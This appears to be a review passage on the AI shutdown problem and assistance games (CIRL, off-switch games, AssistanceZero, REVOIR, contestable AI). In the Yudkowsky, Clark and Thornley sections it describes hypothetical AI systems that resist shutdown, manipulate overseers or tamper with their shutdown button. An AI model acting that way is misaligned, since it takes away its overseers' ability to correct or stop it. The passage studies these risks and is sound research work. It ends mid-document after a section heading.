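The other payment is a simple form of utility indifference. When R shuts down, it receives exactly what it would have expected to earn by continuing from the button. R then has no reason to resist shutdown once it reaches the button, but the payment does not make it indifferent about whether to go there. H's safety therefore depends on a negligible side effect of R's route. If R loses 0.01 by avoiding the button, the faulty R goes there and H can stop it, but if R gains 0.01, perhaps by reusing the button's parts, it avoids the button and H can lose 50. Carey adds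 that the detour can equally represent R removing the parts of itself that carry out a shutdown, so the scheme also fails to make R build obedient helpers.

The compensating reward could also cover the choice of route, but R would then be exactly indifferent, and its choice would often be undefined. A rule that R defers to H in a tie would resolve this, but R would face a tie at every button and so would always defer. In Carey's view, that defeats the purpose of giving R any autonomy.

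### An error that passes the test

Milli and colleagues proposed that R check its model against H's first orders before it starts to disobey. Carey replies that this test misses some errors. Suppose H repeatedly chooses between a good action and a bad one, but R's software records both as the same action and always performs the bad version. R predicts every order, passes the test, and then performs the bad action indefinitely. If the good action was shutting down, R will ignore every later order to shut down.

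A sign error is an extreme case, but Carey argues that a wrong prior or discount factor can cause the same trouble. To be safe from all such errors, R would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so engineers would have to use approximations, which could also contain bugs. Carey concludes that the deference theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

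Carey's alternative is a small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that checks for shutdown commands and can override everything else. The rest of R should have no incentive to damage or ignore the module, and a slight incentive to keep it, even if R's reward function, prior and list of actions are all wrong. Carey thought such a system could be described within CIRL but did not construct one. As the games show, this is difficult because a verified module protects H only if the unverified parts of R do not damage or ignore it.

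### When the agent has nothing left to learn

Carey's faulty R cannot correct its error by learning. In *updated deference*, an online article from about 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described a different problem, which he calls fully updated deference. An agent can learn so much from people that it no longer needs their orders.

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that has three equally likely theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, a programmer lunges for the off switch, and the AI concludes that this theory was wrong. Picking one of the other two would give it a 50% chance of being right, whereas if it lets itself be switched off, people will pursue what they really want. People may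 be less capable than the AI, but shutdown is better as long as they would achieve more than half of what the AI could by pursuing the right theory. With a hundred equally likely theories left, that threshold falls to 1%.

So far this supports deference. Yudkowsky objects that the AI could instead avoid the shutdown, find out by observation which theory is right, and then pursue that theory itself. Suppose the best possible result is worth 1, people left to themselves would achieve 0.7, and the delay for further study reduces the result by 0.05. Guessing is then worth 0.5, shutting down 0.7, and studying first 0.95. Once the AI has learned all it can, it learns nothing new from an order to stop. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist the switch now, while it is still uncertain.

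The off-switch game excludes this option because H's answer is R's only source of information, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged. If the AI's studies lead it to the right answer, people may lose little when it stops deferring. But its rule for learning from people may be wrong and, as Soares and colleagues had warned, leave it uncertain only about the wrong questions. In the blog's example, the AI is certain that people want paperclips, so it asks only for their favourite colour and then resists every attempt to stop it.

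Yudkowsky considers some possible solutions. A designer could make the AI believe that watching people will not tell it what they want, but then it would have no reason to treat their reaching for the switch as evidence of what they want. If no observation can resolve its uncertainty, it will act on the average of its theories, as the coffee robot did. The AI would also resist attempts to edit its learning rule, because the edited version would pursue the wrong thing according to its current rule.

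Yudkowsky thinks people really want an AI that expects its own conclusions to be wrong even after it has taken this expectation into account. He compares this with Death in Damascus, a decision theory puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells you that you will die in whichever of two cities you choose. Some non-standard decision theories can represent such a case, and he suggests them as a direction for research but does not claim that they solve the problem.

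### Russell's reply

Russell answered in the same post, and Astral Codex Ten also printed Yudkowsky's responses. Russell mainly replied that the paperclip example depends on a foolish prior. An AI can become certain of a very bad objective only if its designers gave zero probability to every better objective. With a broad prior, it would narrow down its theories gradually while acting cautiously, observing and asking permission.

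Russell also applied the off-switch game to the option of refusing shutdown and continuing to observe. If the AI cannot be sure that people would allow this, perhaps because it is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, continuing to observe is itself an action it should propose to them. He saw no problem with continuing to observe if it is guaranteed to be harmless.

In Carey's game, a broader prior can make the faulty R obey. Suppose R gives just 1% probability to the correct formula, 2 − 52θ, and H orders the safe action. If R's own formula were right, H would give this order only by mistake, at most one time in 200. If the other formula is right and θ is 1, she would almost always give it. The weights of these two explanations are 0.99 × 0.005 and 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.995, both about 0.005, so R now considers them equally likely. The risky action is worth 28 on average under R's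 own formula and −50 under the other explanation. These average to −11, so R obeys. This works only because R's prior happens to allow for the exact error its programmers made. In general, programmers would have to anticipate such errors, which Carey considers unrealistic.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when more evidence is no longer worth the effort of getting it, which can happen long before the AI is certain. He believed that any learning rule people currently know how to write would leave the AI's average estimate far from what they value. Russell thought a small error would be tolerable, because people would probably still do much better than on their own if the AI pursued an objective that gave them at least 99.9% of what the true one would.

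They did agree that designing a rule for learning values is easier than writing the values down. Russell compared it to writing a square-root algorithm instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky accepted that this was progress towards an AI that people would never need to stop, but not towards one that they could stop. Neither an AI with a perfect rule nor one whose rule had a line missing would let people edit the rule.

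The blogger concluded that the dispute depends on whether the AI could end up with a model of what people want that is wrong and cannot be corrected. Neither side offered evidence of how wrong that model would be if the AI started from a realistic prior.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that even a correct objective is not enough if the agent regards it as settled and sees no value in being corrected. Such an agent with human welfare as its goal has no reason to destroy people, but it can still have a reason to influence the few who hold the veto so that they never use it. If the goal adds up everyone's welfare, harm to a few overseers hardly affects the total. Under Clark's assumptions, the harm deters the agent only if the overseers' share of the population is at least equal to the share of the goal that the agent would gain by capturing them. With a thousand overseers for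 eight billion people, a gain of more than one part in eight million would outweigh the harm.

These thresholds assume that the harm stays with the overseers. They also assume that the most the goal could achieve equals the population's total welfare, which Clark says is stipulated without evidence. The result changes if the agent expects overseers to catch its mistakes, because their veto then has value to the agent, and this value does not shrink as the population grows. An agent that doubted its own competence could have this reason to keep its overseers even if it were certain of its goal.

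### Obedience, vigilance and caution

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result assumes the agent is already trying to maximise a human's utility, which nobody knows how to ensure. Another approach is to define how people want a stoppable agent to behave, and then ask which designs produce that behaviour. Carey and Everitt (2023) did this for a single shutdown request in *Human Control*.

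Their example is a future chatbot whose makers trained it to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It makes two decisions. It first chooses how to conduct the conversation, which can affect whether the user asks it to stop. It then decides whether to stop, and it could instead open a new chat window. Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: if the user were to request shutdown, the agent and any helpers it has created would certainly shut down.
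- Vigilance: the agent ensures that the user requests shutdown whenever, given what she can see, letting it continue would be worse for her than stopping it. She may also request shutdown at other times.
- Caution: stopping the agent would leave her no worse off, on average, than a neutral level that the model sets at 0.

Without the third condition, the agent could make itself so indispensable that even a vigilant user would never want to switch it off.

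Together, the conditions guarantee that the agent does not harm the user on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, she asks it to stop and it does. In every other case, continuing is at least as good as stopping. She therefore does at least as well as with an agent that always stopped, which by the third condition is worth at least 0. But the guarantee would still allow an agent that cures cancer to also manipulate her into giving it more computing power, as long as she is better off overall.

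An agent can also stop at the right times without following instructions. Carey and Everitt call such an agent shutdown aligned. One version of their chatbot confuses the user so that she asks for the opposite of what she wants, then does the opposite of what she asks. She gets what she wants, and if the chatbot is also cautious, it benefits her on average. But if she comes to care mainly about having her requests followed, the chatbot still does the opposite, and the result is worth −1 to her, less than the 0 she would get from shutting it down.

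Carey and Everitt prove that an agent passes a test of this kind exactly when it is obedient and its user is vigilant. The test requires that if the user's wishes change, and her behaviour changes with them, she still does at least as well as if the agent had shut down. The result covers any change that does not make her less vigilant. An agent that predicts her wishes correctly can still fail, because it may make the decision she would have wanted but leave her no way to change it.

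They then prove when a CIRL agent is shutdown aligned. Their conditions are sufficient, so an agent that lacks one of them will not necessarily fail:

1. By the time it decides whether to stop, it knows what she values.
2. Its decision determines whether it really shuts down.
3. She never requests shutdown when it would be better for the agent to continue.
4. It knows everything that she has observed.

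For the agent to follow her instructions, further conditions must hold. It must be cautious, must not shut down in every case, and must remain uncertain, meaning that it can never rule out that she would be better off if it stopped. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that it obeys requests she would actually make, not every request she could make. The requirements to know her values and to remain uncertain are hard to satisfy together. Carey and Everitt say that the assumptions hold only in restricted circumstances.

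They also give an example where CIRL fails. A user prefers one of three options, and the agent can leave her alone or manipulate her. Manipulation shifts one kind of user's answer by one place, from the first option to the second and so on, but doesn't affect the answer of another kind. An agent that leaves her alone and does what she says earns 2/3 with either kind. If the agent instead manipulates her and corrects for the effect it expects, it earns slightly more when it is right about the kind of user, so the CIRL agent does this. If it is wrong about how she reacts, it earns −2/3 even though it shares her objective, and she would have been better off if it had shut down.

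Indifference methods do not ensure vigilance either. Under a later version, causal indifference, the agent plans for both a shutdown request and no request, while ignoring its own influence on which one occurs. This gives it a reason to keep its helpers stoppable, which the original method did not, but no reason to keep the user well informed. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, agents using either method manipulate the user so that she may fail to request a shutdown she needs, and the average result for her is −0.25.

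Their own algorithm maximises any task reward while treating the three conditions as fixed constraints. It finds a policy that meets the constraints if one exists, but someone has to specify them. The definitions of vigilance and caution both refer to what is truly good for the user. If designers could write that down, they could have the agent maximise it directly and would need instructions much less.

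Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan in front of the user, or penalties for actions with large or irreversible effects. They add that existing methods will probably fall short in some cases, since the theorem requires vigilance with probability one. Obedience doesn't depend on the user's values, but it requires a definition of shutdown, which Soares and colleagues had also left open.

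### Three theorems about useful agents

Thornley asked what properties an agent must have if it is not going to interfere with its shutdown button. The resulting theorems do not assume that the agent has learned human values, or even that it maximises expected reward.

In the setting for the first theorem, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. These actions change only the probability of a press. The theorem shows that an agent that prefers what happens if nobody presses the button will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause one. This follows from six conditions:

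- Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It does not care in itself whether it has interfered with the button.
- Moving probability between outcomes that it finds equally good makes no difference to it.
- If it likes one prospect at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, it likes the first at least as much as the third.
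- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two prospects.

The theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the second theorem shows that a useful agent will seldom lack one. In Thornley's example, an agent's job is to discover facts. It can find between zero and five facts in either a short run, which ends in an early shutdown, or a long run. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer within runs of the same length. Suppose it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long one. It must then prefer four facts in a short run to two in a long one, because four is better than three. By this reasoning, the agent can be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run. There are 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run, so it can be indifferent about at most six and must have a preference about at least 30. In those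 cases, it has a reason to influence the button.

The third theorem shows, as the coffee robot illustrated, that a more patient agent will give up more to control its button. A reasonably patient agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. If someone is going to press the button after the first step, the agent will give up those 50 facts and spend the first step preventing the press, so that it can find 101 afterwards. Designers therefore cannot rely on the effort of interfering to deter the agent.

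An agent that is certain to leave its button alone must break at least one condition of these theorems. Thornley looked for a condition that a useful agent could break to remain stoppable, and found none that clearly qualified. The obvious candidate is the condition that the agent does not care about interfering with the button, since developers could train it to dislike doing so. But, as with a penalty for tampering, the agent may learn to avoid only the methods developers tested, and could still build a decoy button. Its dislike might also be strong enough in training but too weak when the agent has unusually much to gain by interfering.

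A less obvious candidate is completeness, a condition of the second and third theorems. It requires the agent, for any two prospects, either to prefer one or to be exactly indifferent. Without it, the agent can have a gap, where it prefers neither prospect and still would not if one became slightly better. Thornley was exploring whether developers could train agents to have such gaps between shorter and longer runs. Clark accepts that the argument about vetoes would not apply to such an agent.

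Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the first theorem shows that shutdown is difficult when it matters most. He gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but drops it when asked. A preference about what happens if nobody intervenes therefore does not settle what an agent will prefer once someone has made a request. Thorstad also argues that an existential catastrophe would frustrate many of the goals an agent might have, including any concern for people. Concluding that an agent would resist shutdown when its actions would lead to such a catastrophe requires further assumptions about what its goals are and how it weighs them. He adds that the technical solutions proposed so far greatly reduce performance, so it matters whether the danger is large enough to justify them. These arguments weaken the claim that resistance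 is likely, but they do not guarantee that an agent will accept shutdown.

### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, rewards the agent for deferring, whatever it believes about H. This breaks the condition that the agent does not care about interfering. R has five separate objectives and adds up their scores, with weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer. For example, suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10 and an irreversible action loses at least 0.5 on the fourth objective. The following weights then satisfy Nayebi's conditions:

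| Objective | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting for H's answer, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | 73 |
| Access to the switch | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as before, as low as −1 if not | 43 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if all of R's messages are true, −1 if any is false | 42 |
| Low impact | 0 if R keeps its other options open, as low as −1 if not | 41 |
| Task | −10 to 10 | 1 |

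If R acts at once, its deference score falls from 1 to −1, which lowers its total by 2 × 73 = 146. The most it could gain is 2 × 42 = 84 for truthfulness, 41 for low impact and 20 for the task, or 145 in all, so it waits. Unlike the R in the original off-switch game, Nayebi's R waits for H no matter how certain it is or how often she errs.

The drawback is that R waits for an answer even when H is likely to be wrong, as with the toddler in the self-driving car. Nayebi proves that deference alone does not make an agent beneficial, since R can wait for permission and then use it to do harm. The proof that H benefits assumes vigilance and caution as Carey and Everitt define them. H must refuse every proposal that she should expect to be worse than shutdown, and shutdown must be harmless on average.

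The guarantee also depends on how accurately R learns the five objectives. Nayebi proves that the probability of a failure, such as acting without permission or lying, is at most a constant multiplied by R's total error. With the weights above, the constant is about 3. If R's estimate of its total score is never wrong by more than 0.002, and its planning falls short of the best by no more than 0.002, the total error is 4 × 0.002 + 0.002 = 0.01 and the bound is about 3%. If the estimate can be wrong by 0.09, the bound exceeds 100%, so there is no guarantee. Wider gaps between the weights would allow larger errors. But the theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any situation, which is much harder to ensure for a trained system than a small average error.

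Nayebi suggests measuring deference in today's language models by the probability that the model gives to a stop token, and truthfulness by checks against retrieved facts. Thornley's worry about training applies to these measures, because an agent that scores well on them may still have learned something narrower than deference.

For tasks with many steps, Nayebi adds a rule that any agent R creates must inherit all five objectives. The theorem for this case requires each safety margin to be larger than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is the sum of the first four weights and the largest weighted task reward. One of these margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, and M is more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, which means a reward one step away counts for less than a ninth of the same reward now. The guarantee thus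 covers only very impatient agents, and Thornley's third theorem links usefulness to patience. The guarantee that H benefits is weaker still, because it requires R's lowest expected task reward to be at least as high as the highest reward possible.

An attacker could also replace the agent's objectives. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever break the rules, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. An efficient randomised check is possible over a fixed number of steps. It can show that R will wait for H during those steps, but not that H will give the right answer.

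## Computing the cooperative game and building assistants on it, 2017–2026

A CIRL agent is useful in practice only if a computer can work out what it should do. In 2016 this was possible only for very small games, because the number of rules the coordinator can give H grows exponentially with the number of possible values of θ.

### A shorter search

Malik and colleagues addressed this growth in 2018 and tested their method on a cooking game. At every step, H and R each add one ingredient or nothing. Only H knows the recipe, and both players receive a reward of 1 if they complete it and 0 otherwise. With two ingredients, each player has three actions, so with six possible recipes the coordinator has 3 × 3⁶ = 2,187 options at every step.

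Exact planning methods start from the last step of a game and work backwards. At each step they apply the Bellman update, which values a plan by adding its immediate reward to the value of what follows. Malik and colleagues changed this update by using the fact that H knows θ. Because the algorithm works backwards, it already has R's response to each action that H might take. It can therefore calculate which action is best for an H who wants soup and which is best for an H who wants a sandwich, without trying every rule. If V(s) is the value of R's plan in state s, where s includes θ, the modified update is

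V(s) = r(s) + γ max E[V′(s′)].

The maximum is over H's actions, s′ is the next state, and V′ is the value of R's plan after H's chosen action.

The algorithm now has to choose only among R's three actions. Malik and colleagues prove that it still finds the best policy, and that the time and memory for each step fall by a factor of the order of the number of rules, which is 729 with six recipes. They measured the time to solve the game with two ingredients:

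| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. The change also improved approximate methods. The largest game that Malik and colleagues solved had about ten billion states.

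The modified update also works when H isn't rational. An average over her actions, weighted by how likely she is to choose each one, can replace the maximum. The only requirement is that these probabilities depend on how good each action is for her, given R's plan.

Even so, planning remained too slow for a robot that has to respond while people act. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identified a class of games that need almost no planning. In these games, each goal has its own signal, an action that H would choose only for that goal, and sending it does not reduce her reward. R then knows the goal after one action, and the computation grows only with the number of goals times the number of actions each player has. The toy-blocks game belongs to this class, but the office-supplies game does not, because an H with θ = 0.48 had to give up 0.04 in reward to teach R.

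Ananthakrishnan and colleagues obtained their learning algorithms for repeated games by turning the choice of policies into a problem with diminishing returns, which computer scientists already know how to solve approximately.

### If people do not teach

A faster algorithm still needs a realistic model of H. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) bases its model on cognitive science research into how teachers choose examples for learners who know they are being taught. In this model, H considers how each possible action would change R's beliefs and how well the two would then do together. She usually picks a good action but sometimes errs. R assumes she reasons this way when it interprets her actions. Her choices and R's interpretation depend on each other, so the algorithm looks for a mutually consistent pair.

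In their example, H wants soup, but R at first believes she wants salad. On her second turn, H does nothing. Someone who wanted salad and was trying to be clear would have added spinach, so R concludes that H wants soup. A robot running standard IRL sees the same behavior but does not infer this.

Fisac and colleagues then calculated how often the pair would cook the right meal when there were four possible recipes. In the IRL column, H acts as if R already knew the recipe. A larger β means more error by H (their own parameter is 1/β):

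| β | Standard IRL | Teaching model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 0.4 | 38% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 97% |
| 0 (no errors) | 71% | 100% |

These figures come from changing H's behaviour and R's interpretation together, so they don't show which matters more. Malik and colleagues varied the two separately. Averaged across four kinds of robot, the pair made the right recipe 94% of the time when H taught without errors and 91% when she made some. When she acted as if alone, success fell to 70% without errors and 41% with them. The choice of robot mattered much less, with average success ranging from 66% to 77%. Most of the gain therefore came from H's teaching, which the designer of R can't program.

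A robot can also do worse if it wrongly expects H to teach it. When H made errors and did not teach, a robot that expected a perfect teacher succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 48% for a robot with the right model of H.

In the toy-block example, suppose R starts by giving the L-shape a probability of 0.7 and the other shape 0.3. A robot that runs standard IRL then always completes the L, so it is right 70% of the time. A robot that expects teaching takes a block at the side as a request for the other shape, so H can get either. But people who want the L and don't teach will put their block at the side half the time and get the wrong shape. Across everyone who doesn't teach, this robot is right 30% + 35% = 65% of the time. If the other shape starts at 0.1, the standard robot is right 90% of the time and the one that expects teaching 55%. Expecting people to teach gives everyone a way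 to correct the robot, but it also leads to more mistakes with people who don't know how the robot will read their actions.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that other researchers have doubted the value of such robots for this reason. They reply that these robots respond more to what people do, however accurate the model is, and so give people more control over the outcome.

Malik and colleagues tested whether people do teach in what they call a very preliminary experiment, in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots. They told participants that one robot was a "student" that expected teaching and that the other would only observe. The student's advantage was marginal over all the tasks (p = 0.08) but significant with five possible recipes, and ten of the 12 participants preferred the student. Many said they had behaved the same way with both robots, and one described choosing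 ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. This suggests that some people teach without prompting. However, ten of the 12 had a technical background, and each task lasted only two steps.

People may also still be learning what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates an H who learns by trial and error which of several options is best. A robot with the right model of how she learns helped her under each of the four imperfect learning methods tested. A robot that assumed she already knew her preferences and only made occasional errors could leave her worse off than no help.

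### Learning and acting in one process

Most work on learning from people separates learning what they want from acting on it. In reward learning, the agent first fits a reward function to people's feedback and then acts to maximise that function. Shah, Freire and colleagues argued against this separation in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). In an assistance game, a single policy both learns and acts, so it can take account of what it will learn later and of how its actions affect what it learns.

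Suppose a robot is making a drink for its owner, who is out, and she is equally likely to want tea or coffee. The right drink is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and waiting to start until she returns reduces the value by 0.3. A robot that has to settle the reward function before acting can guess, which is worth 0.5 on average, or wait and ask her, which is worth 0.7. An assistant can act before it knows which drink she wants, so it can boil the kettle, which is useful for either drink, and ask her when she comes in, which is worth 1. If the cupboard contains only coffee, the assistant has no reason to ask, because her answer could not change what it does.

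Developers usually train language models on human preferences with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of reward learning. People compare the model's replies, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and the language model is then trained to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes two drawbacks. People giving feedback can be fooled, so training can reward a reply that merely looks helpful. Training also scores one reply at a time, which discourages the model from asking a question that would help only later in the conversation. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the user really wanted and covers the whole interaction.

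In the off-switch game, R accepts a "no" because the answer can change its estimate of the reward. In RLHF, developers train the reward model before the user says anything, and her "no" cannot change it unless they collect new feedback and train again. A model trained this way may still stop when told to, because the people giving feedback preferred replies that followed instructions. The deference theorems do not explain or guarantee this obedience.

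### Building houses in Minecraft

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰, based on the video game Minecraft. A person and an assistant build a house from ten types of block (counting air) on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and only the person can see the plan. Each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Both receive a reward of 1 for each correct placement or removal and −1 for each incorrect one.

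They fixed a model of H and looked for R's best response to it instead of solving the full two-player game. Shah and colleagues had shown that finding this best response is a POMDP. This H does not adjust her teaching to the robot, so R can learn only from the kind of signals already built into the model.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard trial-and-error algorithm, failed at this task. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even with several adjustments, its assistant built only 7% of the house. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from acting so that it could place the blocks itself.

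Their own method, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by simulating possible moves. AlphaZero knows the rules and the goal of its game, but an assistant does not know which house the person wants or what she will do next. AssistanceZero therefore learns to predict both:

1. A neural network reads everything that has happened so far. For each position on the grid, it gives the probability of each type of block in the finished house. It also predicts the person's next action, suggests promising actions for the assistant and estimates future reward.
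2. The program simulates sequences of actions, drawing the person's moves from the network's predictions and scoring each block by its average reward over the possible houses.
3. After a batch of play, training adjusts the network to match the real house, the person's real actions, the rewards that followed and the actions that the simulations favoured.

Step 3 requires the true plan of the house, which is available in a simulator but not when an assistant works with a new user. With a simulated H, the trained assistant built 27% of the house and cut her building actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well when it skipped the simulations and used the network's suggestions directly, so the finished assistant need not calculate anything over possible houses when it acts. Training shows only that the assistant behaved well in the situations it met, and a network could behave the same way in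 those situations without staying uncertain in unfamiliar ones.

The choice of human model also made a large difference. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight models with the people's behavior. The model closest to the noisily rational H of the off-switch game predicted people's actions worst. It completed 99% of a house in ten minutes, while people completed 80%. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted people well but completed at most 41%. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with planning and completed 75%.

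With this H, they compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained using the usual steps for language models. One learned to predict a builder's next action, much as a code-completion tool does. The other received further training to imitate an expert human assistant.

| Assistant | House completed | H's building actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
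| Imitates an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The comparison did not include an assistant trained with full RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues thought RLHF would be hard to apply, partly because more than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and it is hard to judge whether a step left was better than a step up. The imitating assistant also learned from only nine sessions of expert behaviour. The results therefore show that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant on a large problem, but not whether that assistant would outperform one trained on preferences.

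Sixteen people then built houses alone and with three assistants, without being told how the assistants differed. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human.

### Corrections in the building game

Participants were particularly impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it worked out the right height and removed the others. This is what CIRL predicts, since breaking a block is strong evidence about the person's plan and the assistant earns more reward by acting on it. Participants did not find the assistant trained to imitate human experts at all helpful.

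This evidence comes from comments and examples. The main measures were building actions and ratings, which do not show how often the assistant missed a correction or put back a block that someone had removed. The game has no stop command or off switch, so the assistant never had to choose between obeying a person and bypassing them. The researchers also did not test a correction that conflicted with a confident prediction, which is where Milli and colleagues expect a well-informed robot to disobey. Every plan was a house from the same collection, and the reward function correctly counted right and wrong blocks, so the kind of error Carey described, where the robot's own reward function is wrong, could not arise.

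### Assistants based on language models

Laidlaw and colleagues also outlined a way to train language models with assistance games. Messages would be the actions, and a written task description, hidden from the assistant, would take the place of θ. One language model would play the user. Another, which could see the description, would judge the result, so an assistant that fooled the simulated user would still score badly. For programming, the hidden goal could be a set of tests, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs the user had not noticed. But the judge would have to be hard to fool, since its mistakes would become part of the reward.

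*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to existing language models without further training. Its assistant, REVOIR, decides whether to ask a question or act. A language model lists several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answer to a possible question under each interpretation and estimates how much the answer would improve its action. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

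For example, suppose the assistant's best interpretation is right with probability 0.8 and a good result is worth 1. Asking a question reveals the right interpretation but reduces the payoff by 0.1, so asking is worth 0.9. If a wrong action is worth 0 and cannot be corrected, acting at once is worth 0.8, so the assistant asks. If the user can correct a mistake, and correcting it reduces the payoff by 0.2, acting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so the assistant acts and relies on her to object.

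REVOIR behaved in this way on a set of ambiguous questions. When simulated users could correct its answers, it asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections fell. With the other methods in that comparison, both the number of questions and the total rose. A language model that simply reasoned for longer before replying tended to ask fewer clarifying questions, but its answers did not consistently improve.

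In a simulated kitchen with hidden preferences such as "use non-dairy milk", REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. However, REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started to act, so this test did not combine asking and acting in a single process, as Shah and colleagues recommend.

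In both tests, a language model played the user. In the question-answering test, the penalty for a mistake depended only on how much the user had to read and write. The experiments included no irreversible actions and gave REVOIR no way to keep a user from objecting. If a designer sets the penalty for a wrong action too low, the assistant will act when it should have asked first.

None of these papers describes an assistant in public use that chooses its actions by solving an assistance game. In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues called pretraining, imitation and RLHF the dominant way to build general assistants and left the use of assistance games for language models to future work. REVOIR's designers name a test with real users as the next step.

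## What ignoring instructions does to a person's power to contest a decision, 2018–2026

When a player broke a block in the building game, the assistant was learning what she wanted for her own house. But many automated decisions affect people the system does not serve, such as a bank customer whose loan application a program refuses. The customer has no off switch and can only contest the refusal, which means giving reasons against it and hoping the bank or the program will change it.

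### What contesting a decision requires

Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, describe contestation as an exchange between a decision system and a contester, who may be a person or another system. It has four components:

- Explanation: the system shows what its decision rests on.
- Grounds: the contester gives a reason why the decision, or the way the system reached it, is wrong.
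- Interaction: each side can put questions and answers to the other.
- Redress: the system can correct whatever a successful objection has shown to be wrong.

Redress separates contestable AI from explainable AI, which typically doesn't require anyone to correct a system after an explanation exposes a fault.

Their example is a program that decides on loans from two facts, whether the applicant has a job and whether she has taken career breaks. It has three rules:

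1. An applicant who has a job and has taken no career breaks counts as continuously employed.
2. An applicant who counts as continuously employed gets the loan.
3. Any other applicant does not.

An applicant who has a job but once took a break does not satisfy rule 1, so rule 3 refuses her. She or someone else can then contest the output, the reasoning behind it or the whole model:

| What is contested | Objection | Explanation it requires |
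|---|---|---|
| The output | She should get the loan, because her employer encouraged her to take the break for training | None, though knowing the reason for the refusal helps |
| The reasoning in her case | Rules 1 and 3 count her parental leave against her | The steps the model took for her |
| The whole model | Rule 1 defines continuous employment too strictly for all applicants | How the model treats everyone |

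An applicant can object to a refusal without knowing the reason for it, but she has to see the reasoning to object to it. Many explanation methods only report which facts counted most, in this case the career break. Leofante and colleagues argue that seeing the rules puts her in a stronger position, because she can then object that they are biased against people who take parental leave. A bank manager or a regulator could raise the same objection to the whole model without referring to any particular applicant.

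Another common method is to tell the applicant what change in her circumstances would have led to a different result. Here, she would learn that she would have got the loan if she had taken no breaks. Leofante and colleagues object that such methods overlook the possibility that the decision was wrong and give her no chance to ask anything further. They also want explanations to be faithful, meaning that they reflect the model's real reasoning. An applicant who receives an unfaithful explanation may waste her effort disputing a rule the model never used.

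In the loan example, redress could mean adding exceptions to rule 1 for training and parental leave. Redress is harder in a neural network because it has no written rules to amend, but Leofante and colleagues point to FIND, a method that provides it for text classifiers. FIND shows users word clouds for certain units in the network, each made up of the words that unit responds to. Users switch off the units they object to, and further training adjusts the network to work without them.

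Leofante and colleagues propose joining the four components with computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents information as arguments that attack or support one another. "Refuse her, because her employment was not continuous" would be one argument, and "the break was training that her employer encouraged" would attack it. The bank could then uphold the refusal only if it had an argument that defeated hers. Their position paper does not test a system, and they expect a complete one to need considerable engineering.

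### An agent that listens and changes nothing

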